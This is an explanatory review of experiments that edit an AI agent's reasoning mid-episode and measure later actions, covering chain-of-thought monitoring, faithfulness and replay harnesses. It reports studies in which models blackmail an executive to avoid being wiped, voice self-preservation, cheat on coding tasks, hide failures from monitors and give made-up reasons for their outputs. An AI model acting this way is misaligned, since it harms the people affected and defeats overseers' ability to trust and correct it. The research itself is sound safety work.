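# Editing an AI agent's reasoning partway through a task and measuring what it does next

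## What it means to intervene on an agent's reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It searches files, runs code or queries a database, reads the result and continues, often for dozens of rounds. Current models write out reasoning in ordinary language before many of these calls. To test whether that reasoning affects what the agent does, researchers can stop a run partway, edit the reasoning, let the agent continue, and compare its later actions with those in unedited runs.

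This experiment is fairly simple when a model writes a few sentences and then answers one question. It is harder with an agent because each action changes what the model reads next. The effect of one altered sentence can therefore spread through the rest of the episode or disappear within a step or two.

### The agent loop and its record

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a small example in its documentation page *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*. A user asks for the total revenue from 150 units sold at $50 each, and how it compares with average monthly revenue. The model reasons that it needs to calculate the revenue first and calls a calculator, which returns 7,500. It then reasons that it should look up the average and queries a database, which returns 5,200. After reasoning once more, it answers that the revenue is 44% above average.

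A turn here means one model call, with its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. (Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" for the whole sequence up to the final answer.) Some agents don't reason at every turn. In a second version of the revenue case, the model reasons only at the start and makes its second tool call without reasoning again, so an experimenter would have only one passage to edit.

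A trajectory is the full record of an episode, with reasoning, tool calls and results in order. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) write it as a list of triples (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂) and so on, each holding a thought, an action and its result. They collected 120 trajectories from three agents that repair software bugs. The agents averaged 34, 29 and 6 rounds per episode.

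A trajectory records text and tool activity, but not the numerical computation inside the model that produces both the reasoning and the tool calls. Reading trajectories therefore can't settle whether the reasoning drives the actions. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled pairs of thoughts and actions by hand and found that the action fitted the thought in 96% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent. This agreement is what one would expect if the thoughts steer the actions, but also if the model's computation had already determined the action before the model wrote a thought to match. Distinguishing the two explanations requires changing the thought and checking whether the action changes.

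Here is a case to work with. A coding agent has to fix a program that prints wrong delivery dates. In its first four turns it reads the bug report, runs the failing test and opens a few files. At turn 5 it writes "the fault is in the date parser" and opens the parser's source code. An experimenter returns the episode to the moment before that tool call, changes the sentence to "the fault is in the time-zone table", and lets the agent continue. Everything before the edit is the prefix, and it stays as it was. Everything after it is the continuation, which the model generates afresh. If edited continuations open the time-zone table more often than unedited ones do, the sentence had an effect on the action. (The comparison has to be between rates, since two runs from one prefix can differ with no edit at all.)

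### Current and retained reasoning

At turn 5, the model has just written the sentence about the date parser and is about to make a tool call, so the sentence is current reasoning. By turn 9, the same sentence may still be in the text the model reads, as retained reasoning. The experimenter can edit the sentence at either point, and learns different things from the two edits.

An edit at turn 5 tests whether the agent acts on what it has just written. By turn 9 the agent has opened the parser, read it and perhaps rewritten a function, and the tool results record all of that. If the experimenter waits until then to change the turn-5 sentence so that it names the time-zone table, the tool results remain and contradict it. This later edit tests whether the agent still draws on its earlier notes or works out the state of the task from files and outputs. An agent could closely follow each sentence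 as it writes it, yet be almost unaffected when someone deletes that sentence four turns later. The reverse also seems possible, for instance when an early turn holds a plan that no tool result repeats.

The software around a model determines whether any reasoning is retained to edit. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, in a version from August 2025, describes a system that dropped earlier reasoning from the model's context but required developers to send it back along with tool results. The company's current page, *Thinking*, also tells developers to return reasoning "complete and unmodified" during a tool loop. Developers can't easily edit it because they see at most a summary, and the full text is encrypted. Outside researchers who want to edit raw reasoning therefore work mostly with models that expose it.

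### The experiment on a single answer

The method predates today's agents. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied it to a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions from eight tasks. Before each answer, the model wrote out its reasoning, called a "chain of thought", which averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. In another, they used a second model to write a mistake into one sentence, then had the original model regenerate the reasoning after that sentence and answer.

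Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. If that is right, how much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on both the model and the task, so a figure for one combination can't be applied to another.

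Two further experiments tested whether the reasoning improved accuracy through something other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. These findings come from one 2023 model and may not hold for current ones.

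### Influence is not faithfulness

Lanham and colleagues use "faithfulness" in their title to mean that the reasoning text accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. The word has since caused some confusion. Editing the text instead measures causal influence, which is whether changing the text changes what the model does. Either property can be present without the other, as the coding agent example shows.

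Suppose the bug report contains a senior engineer's remark, "probably the date parser again", and this remark led the model to suspect the parser. The reasoning at turn 5 doesn't mention the engineer and cites a line in a log file instead. When the experimenter swaps the sentence, the agent opens the time-zone table. The written reasoning therefore influenced what the agent did next, even though it gave the wrong reason for suspecting the parser.

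Now suppose that an error trace from turn 4 names a function in the parser, that the model went by this trace, and that the reasoning gives exactly this as its ground. The experimenter makes the same swap and the agent opens the parser anyway, because the trace is still in the prefix and the model can use it directly. The report was accurate and the action didn't depend on it. (A null result can also mean that the model took the new sentence for a slip and corrected it, which is more of a worry when the replacement is something the model would hardly have written itself.)

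Part of the literature defines the distinction away. *LIFT* (2025) uses a score called truncation faithfulness for step *i* of a piece of reasoning:

log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before *i*)

The measure is the drop in the answer's log-probability when step *i* and everything after it are removed. It is a reasonable measure of how much the answer depends on those steps, but it doesn't capture whether they describe the model's actual grounds. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on, and recommends testing for faithfulness by altering steps and observing the answer. This test is better at casting doubt on a trace than at confirming that it is faithful. If the answer stays the same however the steps are altered, the reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached it, but an answer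 that changes with the steps shows only that the model uses the text it wrote.

There is evidence that reasoning's faithfulness and its influence on the answer can occur separately in practice. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Where the cue changed the answer, they tracked the probability of that answer after each step of reasoning. In two small models trained on the outputs of a stronger one, the reasoning often raised the probability of the cued option without acknowledging the cue. In QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, the probability was high from the start and stayed flat, even where the reasoning openly credited the cue. Acknowledging one planted cue is a narrow measure of faithfulness, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues leave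 agents to future work, but the results are hard to reconcile with any definition that equates faithfulness with influence on the answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) adds a reason to expect many null results. Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, models often committed to an answer internally at a different point from where the text reached one. The most common mismatch was that the model had already committed and kept writing. Editing sentences written after that commitment would presumably have little effect, however sensible the sentences look.

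It is also easy to strongly influence a model's output by editing its reasoning, and the model may later explain that output in other terms. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models requests such as listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning telling the model to leave out an obvious entry, such as Einstein, because it hates humans. The obvious entries appeared in over 99% of normal answers, but after the insertion they appeared in only 26% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% from two Qwen models. When the models were asked why the entry was missing, their answers gave the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases and otherwise gave a made-up, more respectable one.

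None of these experiments gives direct access to the model's real reasons. Lanham and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their own work, and it also applies to editing an agent's reasoning. Edits can show that the written reasoning influences what the agent does next, but claiming that it faithfully reflects the model's real reasons requires further evidence.

### Why the final answer is too narrow a measure

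A second problem with agents is deciding what to compare. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses the older design almost unchanged. It replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from that point and compares the final answers.

With the coding agent, that means comparing the final patches from the edited and unedited agents. Suppose the edited agent opens the time-zone table, rewrites two entries, runs the tests, sees new failures, undoes its changes, goes back to the parser and submits the same patch as the unedited agent. The comparison would show no effect, even though the edit determined what the agent did for several turns, including writing to a file that other programs may read. If the table had been a live database, that temporary change would have been the most important part of the episode.

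Agents also take detours of this kind when no experimenter intervenes. Bouzenia and Pradel describe a run in which an agent had found a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available at iteration 6, but the run continued to iteration 38. A score based on the patch alone would not reflect those 32 extra iterations.

An agent can reach the same result through actions that use more resources or carry more risk, and those actions matter a great deal to anyone worried about what agents do with their access. The measured outcome of an edit therefore has to be the whole sequence of actions, including the final answer.

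### Reading reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Developers already use models' written reasoning to monitor for safety problems. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a statement with authors from several competing laboratories, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that overseers can read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that the method is imperfect and may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that the company monitors full trajectories, including reasoning, in its internal work, and has added misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which the model calls tools. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, find that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voiced similar concerns about their newest models.

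A monitor may not need the reasoning to have causal influence, because a sentence that plays no part in producing an action can still predict it. Guan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper of December 2025, that the reasoning doesn't even need to be faithful. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful, and they show that monitors that see only the reasoning do much better than monitors that see only actions and final outputs.

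If the agent would open the parser whatever it wrote at turn 5, then nothing ties that sentence to the action, and the agent could write something misleading there without doing the task any worse. Davies and Bearman's first condition for monitoring is therefore that the reasoning be necessary for complex tasks. Guan and colleagues report a consistent result. In one set of tasks, where the tools were broken or vital information was missing, they found misbehaviour that left no sign in the reasoning. The misbehaviour consisted of claiming success or hiding the failure, and a lie of this sort takes no planning.

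The paper also includes "intervention evaluations", which are easy to confuse with edits to reasoning. Guan and colleagues change the agent's input or environment but leave its reasoning alone. They add a hint to a question, a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms, or a personal detail to the stored memory of a user. They measure whether the agent's behaviour shifts, then test whether a monitor can find evidence in its output that the added material was responsible. For the coding agent, this would mean adding "I suspect the time-zone table" to the bug report and checking whether the agent's reasoning mentions the suggestion.

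The position of inserted text can change how a model treats it. In a case study, Hao and colleagues placed one hint, to leave Lincoln off a list, in different positions. The model treated the hint as the user's wish when it was in the user's prompt, but as its own decision when it was inside the reasoning. Changing the input therefore tests the link from input to reasoning, while editing the reasoning tests the link from reasoning to action. An agent could do perfectly on the first test, crediting the bug report every time it follows it, and still fail the second by opening the same file no matter which file its reasoning names at turn 5.

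## Ways of changing the reasoning text

Suppose the coding agent's reasoning at turn 5 is three sentences long: "All the failing dates fall in March. The fault is in the date parser. I'll open its source." An experimenter can delete a sentence, cut the passage short, replace a sentence, insert a new one, or discard a sentence and let the model write its own in the same place. Each operation leaves the model with different text to read and lets the experimenter answer a different question. Some published results look contradictory mainly because the experimenters used different operations, or used the same one for different purposes.

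### Five operations

Deletion removes some text and keeps what surrounds it. It tests whether the agent needs the removed text, given everything else it can still read. If the experimenter deletes the middle sentence, the model reads that the failing dates fall in March and that it will open "its source", with nothing for "its" to refer to. Such a gap can itself confuse a model, so deletion works better on whole passages of retained reasoning. For example, the experimenter might remove all the reasoning the agent wrote at turn 2 but keep that turn's tool call and result. When deleting current reasoning, the experimenter also has to decide whether the model may reason again before it acts. If it may, it can write the missing thought back, and agents that lose earlier reasoning sometimes reason for longer afterwards.

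Truncation keeps the reasoning up to a chosen point and drops the rest. If the experimenter cuts it after the first sentence, the model reads only that the failing dates fall in March. Closing the reasoning there and making the model call a tool shows whether it had already chosen a file by that point. Lanham and colleagues ran this test on single answers. If the model is instead allowed to keep reasoning, the experiment becomes a form of resampling.

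Replacement swaps a sentence for one with different content, such as "the fault is in the time-zone table", to test whether the action follows the content. Unlike with deletion, the experimenter can predict a particular action, which makes it easier to tell an effect of the content from mere disruption. However, the text after the replaced sentence can contradict it. In this example, "I'll open its source" fits both the original claim and the replacement, but "I'll open the parser" would not fit the replacement. It is safer to discard everything after the replaced sentence and let the model write it again, as Lanham and colleagues did with their planted mistakes.

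Insertion adds a sentence and keeps the original text. For example, after its own remark about the parser, the model might read, "But the time-zone table could be at fault too." This tests whether a new idea can redirect the agent. It doesn't show that the original remark influenced the agent, because an agent could disregard its own remark and still respond to the added one.

Resampling discards a sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue from the same prefix many times, so all the reasoning text it reads is its own. Some continuations will again give the parser as the cause, in different words, and others will give a different cause. Comparing their outcomes shows what difference it made that the model wrote the original sentence rather than another it might have written there. However, the experimenter can't choose the wording, and if the model would nearly always write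 a particular sentence, there are few alternatives to compare it with.

Not every commercial interface allows these operations, since some refuse edited reasoning altogether.

### Recipes for a wrong thought

Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, give unusually explicit recipes for writing replacement text. They were studying whether signals inside a model that predict a step's correctness still work when an earlier step is wrong, so they needed trajectories with exactly one bad turn. They took 229 trajectories from GTA and 1,000 from ToolBench, two collections of tool-using tasks. In each trajectory, they randomly picked a turn other than the last and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite it in one of four ways. The right-hand column below adapts these to the coding agent.

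| Corruption | What the rewriter changes | A version for turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | The thought, which now contains a fluent but flawed inference | "All the failing dates fall in March, so the leap-year rule must be wrong." |
| Observation misinterpretation | The thought, which now contradicts the tool result just before it | The error trace names the parser, but the thought claims it names the time-zone table |
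| Stale memory | The turn, which now relies on information that later evidence overturned | The thought goes by a file path that turn 3 showed to be out of date |
| Tool misuse | The tool call, which now has the wrong tool or the wrong arguments | The thought stays as it was, and the agent opens the wrong file |

Of the four types, only reasoning errors and misread observations are clearly edits to reasoning. Tool misuse is an edit to an action, and a stale memory could appear in either the reasoning or an action. Results that pool the four types therefore don't isolate the effect of flawed reasoning.

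For a reasoning error, Kim and colleagues tell the rewriter to make the mistake subtle and plausible and to keep "the same tone, format, and length". This instruction is worth copying because it removes some of the more obvious signs of tampering. But the prompts need tightening, because the rewriter receives and returns the whole turn and can change the tool call along with the thought. An experimenter interested only in reasoning would have to keep the original call unchanged, or drop it and let the agent make a new one.

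The procedure also leaves every later turn unchanged, including the tool results. That suits a study that scores a fixed final turn and never lets the agent continue. If the agent does continue from the edited transcript, it could see a request for one file followed immediately by the contents of another.

Another, less visible problem is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the errors but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read them. A mistake that is plausible for one model may be one that another would rarely write.

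### Resampling a sentence and keeping its content out

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) centers on this problem. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before it, and off-policy otherwise. A handwritten sentence is off-policy, and so is a sentence that the same model wrote in another context.

Their main case is a blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional firm, and learns from the inbox that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models. At every sentence of every trace, they resampled the rest 100 times. Another model then sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Although the model plays an agent, it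 reads all the emails at once and writes a single response, so it gets no tool results along the way that could correct or reinforce an edit.

They define the importance of sentence Sᵢ as

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the outcome when the original sentence Sᵢ stays, A′ is the outcome after resampling, and Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in place of Sᵢ. The sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. To judge this, the researchers convert sentences to numerical vectors and keep pairs with below-median similarity. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

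If the coding agent opens the parser 80% of the time and the time-zone table 20% of the time when the original sentence stays, and opens each 50% of the time when it writes something different, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the split moves only to 78% and 22%, the divergence is about 0.001.

This measure has a weakness, which is that a discarded idea can come back. The model might write "Let me look at the failing dates again" where the parser sentence stood and then blame the parser two sentences later. The outcome would hardly change, and the sentence would look unimportant even if the idea in it decided everything. Macar and colleagues therefore add a stricter version, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

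importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

This measure counts only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears later. A companion measure, resilience, records how hard the content is to remove. The procedure removes the sentence, resamples, and searches the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, it resamples from the matching sentence. The score is the number of rounds that the content survives.

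Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the strict measure was about 0.001 to 0.003, which in the coding example would be a shift of two or three percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect. On the simpler measure, all the categories had scored about the same.

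The result for plans is easy to overinterpret because the strict measure discards continuations based on what happens after the edit, and whatever makes the content reappear may also drive the outcome. If we keep only the continuations in which the coding agent never blames the parser again, the agent will open the parser in few of them, since it would usually mention the parser before opening it. This would happen even if the original sentence had no influence. Similarly, a continuation that contains no blackmail plan will seldom end in blackmail, whatever the first planning sentence contributed.

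The finding on self-preservation is more reliable, because this kind of selection would more likely exaggerate an effect than hide one, and the figure is still close to zero. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also changed little. Macar and colleagues treat this as a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a part, because a motive can affect what the model does without the model writing it down.

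Resampling at this depth takes a lot of compute, so the same researchers tried a less demanding design on a hiring task, in which Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 traces for each version of each of eight résumés, resampled once from every sentence, grouped similar sentences into clusters, and measured how the rate of "yes" changed after a sentence of each kind. The reminder that the question is only "whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate by as much as 7.5 percentage points on one résumé. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. Ranking the two sentences by how often they accompany a decision would have put them in the wrong order.

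A last variant keeps the reasoning and changes the prompt. The researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, swayed a small DeepSeek model towards a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint, placed its opening sentences after the same question with the hint removed, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence was responsible. Replacing sentences one at a time could easily miss an influence spread across a passage in this way.

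### Does it matter who could have written the text?

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy with off-policy text by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many candidates from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. They ran the same comparison in a whistleblowing scenario and on mathematics problems.

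In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the off-policy sentences mostly changed the outcome little. Resampled sentences changed it much more, in some cases eliminating the behaviour entirely. The researchers also used the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to classify whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing its plan, or changed its plan.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
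|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |

In the blackmail case, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. Most of the difference was a higher rate of acknowledgement, and the rates of plan shift were within about five points of one another. In mathematics the pattern partly reversed. Resampled sentences were the most likely to have no local effect, and handwritten ones were the least likely. Macar and colleagues suggest that correcting a calculation depends less on context than changing strategy does. That seems reasonable, and it means the advantage of on-policy text may not hold for all kinds of reasoning.

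Macar and colleagues think off-policy text has a weak effect because it triggers error correction. In slides from March 2026, they describe the model's apparent reaction as "not me" or "not relevant". In one of their examples, the model has just noted that only Kyle can start the wipe. The researchers insert "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model goes straight on to quote an email about Kyle's keycard.

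Resampled sentences may differ from handwritten ones in content as well as origin. The filter selects sentences by meaning, such as doubt, but doesn't remove anything else they express. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows an idea about getting hold of Kyle's passcode, so it dismisses that plan as well as expressing doubt. The handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" doesn't dismiss any particular plan. Comparing the two is therefore partly a comparison between a specific objection and a vague one.

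A resampled sentence can influence the model only through its words, because the prefix is the same in both cases and the model has only text to go on. Those words may still include extra content, such as the name of an alternative plan. Selection can also affect which positions can be edited. The filter has no candidates to keep where a model never voices doubt, so on-policy edits are available mainly at points where the model might have wavered anyway.

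Macar and colleagues had an agent with access to the model's word-by-word probabilities write sentences to insert, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. High probability alone apparently doesn't make resampled text effective. The next control would be to handwrite sentences that are just as specific as the resampled ones, matched for length and for the plans and people they mention. If those worked equally well, the advantage would come from what the sentences say, and whether they were on-policy would matter little.

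### Steering with text the model would not write

A separate set of experiments on steering had nearly the opposite result. The experimenters edited the reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek R1, to change their final behaviour in five settings: complying with harmful requests, blackmail, complying when the prompt warns that refusal will trigger retraining, recognising that a task is a test, and cheating on a coding task.

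One study compared three methods of changing the reasoning text. Targeted substitution cuts the reasoning at a phrase such as "I should refuse" and inserts a prepared sentence such as "I will help with this request". Random insertion adds the same kind of prepared text at random points, spaced on average about a tenth of the reasoning's length apart. The on-policy method targets the same phrases as targeted substitution, but has the model regenerate the text until the phrase no longer appears, with up to ten attempts.

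Random insertion generally worked best. Targeted substitution did better only on the coding task, and on-policy resampling was ineffective in all five settings. (Without extra steering text in the prompt, no method produced harmful compliance, because the model refused almost at once and left hardly any reasoning to edit.)

In one comparison, off-policy text had a weak effect and resampling had a strong one. The other comparison had the opposite result, even though both included blackmail and a version of DeepSeek R1. The designs differ enough to explain most of the disagreement.

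The two groups mean different things by on-policy resampling. Macar and colleagues keep only sentences that express something new, such as doubt, so the selected text pushes the model in a particular direction. The steering experiments only reject a particular phrase and accept whatever the model writes instead. A model planning blackmail can then avoid the word "leverage" and describe the same plan in other words, which is roughly what the experimenters saw. This is what one would expect from measurements of resilience, which show that planning content is hard to remove.

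The off-policy text was also milder than the steering text. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of inserting one sentence like "But I'm not sure", whereas the steering text could be blunt ("So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation") and could be inserted repeatedly. Repetition helped in at least one case, a request for advice on insurance fraud, where DeepSeek R1 reasoned its way back to a refusal after one substitution but complied after two. Bluntness probably matters more, though, since Hao and colleagues needed only one inserted order to keep names like Einstein off most lists. No one seems to have varied the source of the text, its bluntness and the number of insertions in one experiment, which would be needed to settle how much each contributes.

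The goals also differ, which matters more for anyone studying agents. Someone steering a model can use any text that changes its behaviour as intended. But a researcher who wants to know whether the coding agent's remark about the parser led it to open the parser needs to know what it would have done without that remark. Filling the reasoning with orders to open the time-zone table would no doubt get the agent to open it. This would show that the agent can follow instructions in its reasoning, but not whether the original remark influenced it.

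### Whether models notice the edit

If off-policy text fails because models recognise it as foreign, that recognition should be detectable. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless preferences such as indie games versus blockbuster games. They kept questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then planted text on the model's side of the conversation that argued for a given option. In one version, they planted unfinished reasoning, which the model had to continue before answering.

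The two measures were detection and resistance. The model detects the edit if, when asked afterwards, it says that someone else wrote part of its text. It resists the edit if its final answer moves away from the planted position, whether or not it reports anything odd.

When researchers planted reasoning that opposed a preference of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model detected the edit about 35% of the time and raised no false alarms on untouched text. It resisted the planted reasoning 49% of the time, and in about a quarter of all cases it resisted without detecting the edit. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers ask, and detection reached 95% under the most favourable questioning they tried. Because outsiders can't pre-write the native reasoning of closed models like this one, the researchers instead planted a reasoning block in the visible response, which is not quite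 equivalent.

Detection and resistance depended on different features of the planted reasoning. When a different model rephrased it, Anthropic's models detected it far more often but didn't consistently resist it more. When it argued against the model's own preference, resistance rose sharply in all eight models tested. Matching the model's style may therefore keep it from recognising an edit, but may not keep it from drifting back to what it would have done anyway. Drift that the model doesn't mention is harder to deal with than detection, because the results look just like those of an agent that ignores its reasoning.

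Wang and colleagues also asked models about longer agent transcripts, including software repair tasks much like the coding agent's. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own repair transcripts from those of other models, but some of that ability depended on accidental formatting differences. The evaluation software had left hidden tags in messages written by another model, GPT-5.2. Opus mentioned the tags as a clue, and its attributions changed substantially once the researchers removed them. Some models were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. In another test, the researchers gave 14 models ordinary conversations with a replaced turn and told them only to continue. The models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted, though newer models may well notice more.

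Other experiments suggest that models, if anything, too readily accept text that appears as their own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and then asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other runs, they also presented the same claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a memory block. The best of these labels raised the share of responses that explicitly named and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain did not come merely from showing the claim again.

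In a related test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve, the model adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when it appeared under one of the other labels.

These numbers may not apply to current agents. Each combination had only 30 tasks, and for the main comparison Chen and colleagues had picked tasks on which the model had already let the error stand. Models trained to reason at length did much better unaided, and DeepSeek-R1 caught every planted error in a small check. Results from planted errors also call for caution in general. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a 64.5% "blind spot" across 14 non-reasoning models, meaning the rate at which they fail to correct an error planted in their own text that they do correct in a user's. For errors that models made themselves, it establishes only that they had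 the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8%. Authorship doesn't always matter either. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four models were little or no more reluctant than a fresh model to accept a verified fix to their own draft.

Still, an 83% adoption rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that foreign text in a model's reasoning has little effect. The most likely explanation is that the next line of a calculation uses a planted wrong product, whereas "But I'm not sure" contains nothing for the next sentence to use. This would fit the mathematics results of Macar and colleagues, where handwritten insertions were rarely ignored. It also suggests that "the fault is in the time-zone table" could work fairly well as a handwritten replacement, since it indicates which file the agent should open, provided that nothing in the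 prefix plainly contradicts it.

An experimenter can easily check whether the model noticed an edit by copying the edited run, asking the model in the copy whether it wrote the reasoning itself, and then discarding the copy. The question has to come after the agent has acted, because a warning can change how it behaves. When Wang and colleagues warned models beforehand that someone might have planted text, the models detected and resisted more of it, but they also began to disown text that no one had touched.

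## Restoring an episode and letting it continue

To edit the coding agent's reasoning at turn 5, an experimenter has to restore both the text and the files to their state at that turn. The text alone is enough for a model that answers a single question, because the model had nothing else to work from. Suppose the coding agent rewrote a function in the parser at turn 7. If the experimenter restores the text from turn 5 but leaves the files as they were at the end of the run, the agent will open the parser and find a repair it has no record of making.

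A replay harness is software that restores an episode to a chosen turn, applies an edit, and lets the agent continue with working tools.

### What the harness has to record

The model's next action can depend on anything in the text it reads, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, every earlier message and tool result, and any retained reasoning. The harness should save all of this text exactly, since transcripts made for people to read often omit parts.

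Even the saved request may differ from the input the model received. Anthropic's interface drops earlier reasoning on some older models. It also disables reasoning for a request, without raising an error, if a developer switches reasoning on or off in the middle of a tool loop. An experimenter who missed this could compare an agent that reasons with one that doesn't and attribute the difference to the edit.

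The harness also needs the exact model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The version matters because providers can change a closed model during a study.

Restoring an episode also means restoring everything outside the text, such as files, databases, running programs, the clock, and the state of any random-number generator that a tool uses. Some of this is easy to overlook. Part of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. The study's harness restored the database and the transcript but not the Python interpreter, so any variables the agent had defined were gone when it resumed. Every condition shared this gap, which keeps the comparisons fair, but no resumed agent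 was in quite the same position as one that had never stopped.

### From recording to continuation

For the coding agent, the whole procedure could run as follows.

1. Run the agent once, saving every request to the model, every response, and every tool call with its full result.
2. Save the outside state during the run, at least before each turn that might be worth editing. For turn 5, this means the files and any test database as they stood after turn 4.
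3. Create an isolated copy of the environment and restore it to that state.
4. Check the copy against the record, either by comparing the files and databases directly or by repeating the recorded actions and comparing their results. If anything differs, fix the harness or drop the episode.
5. Rebuild the text for turn 5, change the chosen sentence, and confirm that everything else is the same.
6. Let the model continue, with its tool calls running for real inside the copy.
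7. Record the continuation in as much detail as the original run, then discard the copy.
8. Go back to step 3 for each further continuation, including those that keep the original text.

### AgentLens as a worked case

AgentLens is a tool for recording and rerunning agents. According to its overview page, Dreadnode's *agent lens*, it saves every step, tool call, tool result and block of reasoning, and tracks file changes in a hidden Git repository. Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay* describes four ways to rerun what it has saved.

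| Mode | What AgentLens does | Do tools run? | What it can show about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn resample | Sends one recorded request again, unchanged, as often as the user likes | No | How often the agent would choose the parser at turn 5 anyway |
| Intervention | Lets the user edit a recorded request, then sends it | No | Whether different text or a different tool result changes the next tool call |
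| Session resample | Runs a whole session again from its starting point | Yes | How much complete runs vary |
| Turn replay | Restores the text and files to a chosen turn and continues from there | Yes | Where the episode can go from turn 5 onwards |

The modes that don't run tools use little compute, but they stop at the next response. An experimenter could replace the result of turn 4 with "file not found" and see whether the agent still asks to read the parser, but not what it would do after reading it.

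To branch at turn 5 in turn replay mode, AgentLens cuts the transcript just after turn 4's tool calls and makes a separate working copy of the files. It then gives the model the original results of those calls, and the model writes a new response and continues from there. Several continuations can run at once without changing one another's files. The files come from the latest snapshot at or before the chosen turn. AgentLens marks snapshots only where it detected a write, so any write it missed could be absent from the copy. The documentation calls this mode experimental and warns that it "likely has bugs".

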